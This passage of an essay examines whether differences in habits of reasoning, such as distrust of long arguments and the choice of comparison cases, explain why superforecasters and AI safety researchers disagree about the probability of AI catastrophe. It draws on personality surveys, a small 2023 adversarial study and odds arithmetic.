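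Superforecasters have trained differently, on short-range questions where base rates are usually more useful than clever stories. If this taught them to distrust clever stories, their training would be a cause of their habits of reasoning, not an alternative explanation of the divergence. The distrust might then not transfer well to other kinds of question. There is little evidence either way. Kestin and Soares found no difference between the academics in their audience and everyone else, but they didn't separate people by field, such as physics, history or engineering.

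Loyalty may also explain some of the disagreement. Each group in the 2023 study cared most about whether its own trusted experts would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much of this comes from a wish to fit in and how much from trust in those experts' evidence. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same new argument with and without its author's name.

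People's habits of judgement also affect whom they trust. Those who think a track record is the best sign of good judgement will listen to superforecasters, who have a long list of scored predictions, while those who think understanding the mechanism matters more will listen to alignment researchers, who have spent years on the problem itself. But a person who joins a group for friends or a job may pick up its way of reasoning. If that happens often, studies of the two groups will find a difference in temperament that was caused by group membership.

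### Are the habits general?

If someone habitually doubts long arguments or unprecedented dangers, the habit should show up when they think about other subjects. Psychologists have looked for stable traits that go with opinions about AI, though usually opinions about AI in general. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 Americans a questionnaire on how favourably they viewed AI, along with tests of the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), three darker traits such as narcissism, and readiness to believe in conspiracies.

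Agreeable people viewed AI more favourably, while older people and those inclined to believe in conspiracies viewed it less favourably. Together, the traits, age and gender accounted for 14% of the variation in attitudes. Openness and conscientiousness, which people had guessed might separate the two groups in the 2023 study, did not significantly predict attitudes to AI once Stein and colleagues controlled for the other traits, although openness came close.

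*GAAIS-J*, a 2025 study that tested a Japanese version of another questionnaire, found a different pattern. Openness and conscientiousness had the strongest correlations with favourable attitudes to generative AI, at about 0.3 each, and more neurotic people tended to be more negative. In that sample, more open people were less negative about AI, contrary to the guess about the worried group. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

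Neither set of results helps much to predict who would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Many AI safety researchers like using AI but fear where it is heading, and someone who dislikes it because of lost jobs or surveillance might think extinction absurd. The personality tests also don't measure the habits that matter here. Knowing that someone is conscientious, meaning organised and careful, doesn't tell us whether they start from a probability of 0.01% or 10% when they hear about a new danger.

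Research on beliefs about the end of the world comes closer, because it covers several dangers at once. The University of California, Irvine's School of Social Ecology reports that in a survey of 1,409 Americans from a range of religious backgrounds, about a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers separated five aspects of these beliefs, including when the end will come, who controls it and what happens afterwards. People's answers were related to their attitudes towards climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and new technologies. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, these beliefs also help predict whether someone will want to prevent a global crisis or ignore it.

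So people seem to have outlooks on catastrophe that carry over from one danger to another. But these are beliefs about what will happen, often religious ones, and a person can hold them with either strict or lax standards of evidence. Few of the people surveyed would have spent 80 hours weighing the case for AI risk.

The best evidence about people who have thought hard about the probabilities is still the 2022 tournament, in which specialists were more worried than superforecasters about every danger. This could be because specialists have a more worried outlook in general, or because people choose to specialize in dangers that already worry them. These explanations predict different views outside specialists' own fields. If AI specialists also give much higher figures than superforecasters for asteroids and volcanoes, selection into AI research can't be the main reason, unless the field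 attracts people who worry about everything.

### Explanation or label?

Explaining disagreement over AI risk by "epistemic temperament" could be circular. If the only sign that a person distrusts long arguments is that they reject the argument about AI, then "distrust" is just another name for the rejection and can't explain it. A student doctor in a play by Molière makes the same mistake when he says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

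This complaint partly applies to the 2023 study. After testing other explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues drew on participants' remarks to describe "fundamental worldview disagreements", and said that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. The disagreement those explanations don't account for will reflect some differences in temperament, but also ambiguous questions, hurried answers, cruxes nobody thought of and any social pressure.

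Some of the evidence for these habits is more direct than the disagreement left unexplained by other factors. A theoretical solution to alignment would have reassured the worried group but not the sceptics, so the groups differ in how they respond to a particular kind of evidence as well as in their estimates. Three of the eleven sceptics also named the long chain of conditions needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. However, both observations still concern AI, and a person might doubt theoretical solutions to alignment because they know how often such solutions have failed in practice, which would be a belief about alignment research rather than a general habit.

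The label can also hide a lot of variety. The sceptics' estimates were so far apart that whatever outlook they shared did little to make them agree on a number. The outlook does not seem to be fixed either. Superforecasters changed their views of AI's future importance more than experts did in 2026. This is easier to explain if they started from a low prior and updated on what they saw than if they ignore evidence of rapid change.

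A direct test would first measure people's habits of reasoning on subjects unrelated to AI. Researchers could give people arguments of various lengths about obscure questions with known answers, half of the arguments sound and half unsound, and record how far each one changed their minds. They could also describe an imaginary new technology and ask people which past cases they would compare it with. They would then ask the same people to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and see how much adding these scores improved predictions based on knowledge, values and profession.

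Measuring how much of the divergence these habits explain would take far more people than the 22 who took part in 2023. When planning one study, Stein and colleagues calculated that they needed 123 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss effects as large as those psychologists have found for personality. Measuring the habits before asking about AI would remove the circularity, but it wouldn't prove that the habits cause the estimates, since an unmeasured factor such as education might affect both.

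### How large a share

No study has directly measured how much of the gap comes from temperament, so any answer has to combine several indirect results. There is good evidence that differences in values and near-term forecasts explain only a small part of the gap in probability estimates between well-informed people. There is also fairly good evidence that the two groups in the 2023 study weighed theory and demonstrations differently when they thought about AI. Habits of judging evidence therefore probably explain some of the gap, but the evidence comes from one small study and doesn't show how much.

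These habits plausibly explain more than half of the divergence. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is 7.7 doublings of the odds. For the wider set of bad outcomes from AI, the medians were 7.6% and 35% before 2100, a gap of 2.7 doublings, and 30% and 40% over the next thousand years, a gap of 0.6. About five of the 7.7 doublings therefore come from disagreement over whether a disaster would go as far as extinction or permanent collapse, and another two from disagreement over whether it would happen this century.

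Default scepticism and the choice of comparison cases should have the most effect on whether people think AI will cause extinction, and whether they think it will do so this century. But someone could also doubt either claim because they know a lot about epidemics or robotics. Part of the narrowing also comes from adding up different fears.

Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain after accounting for technical knowledge, training, selection and trusted peers, or whether the habits are general or appear only when the subject is AI. On the available evidence, the habits could explain anywhere from a modest fraction to nearly all of what values and near-term forecasts leave unexplained. Narrowing that range would take a study like the one described above with several hundred people, including some who have never worked on AI.
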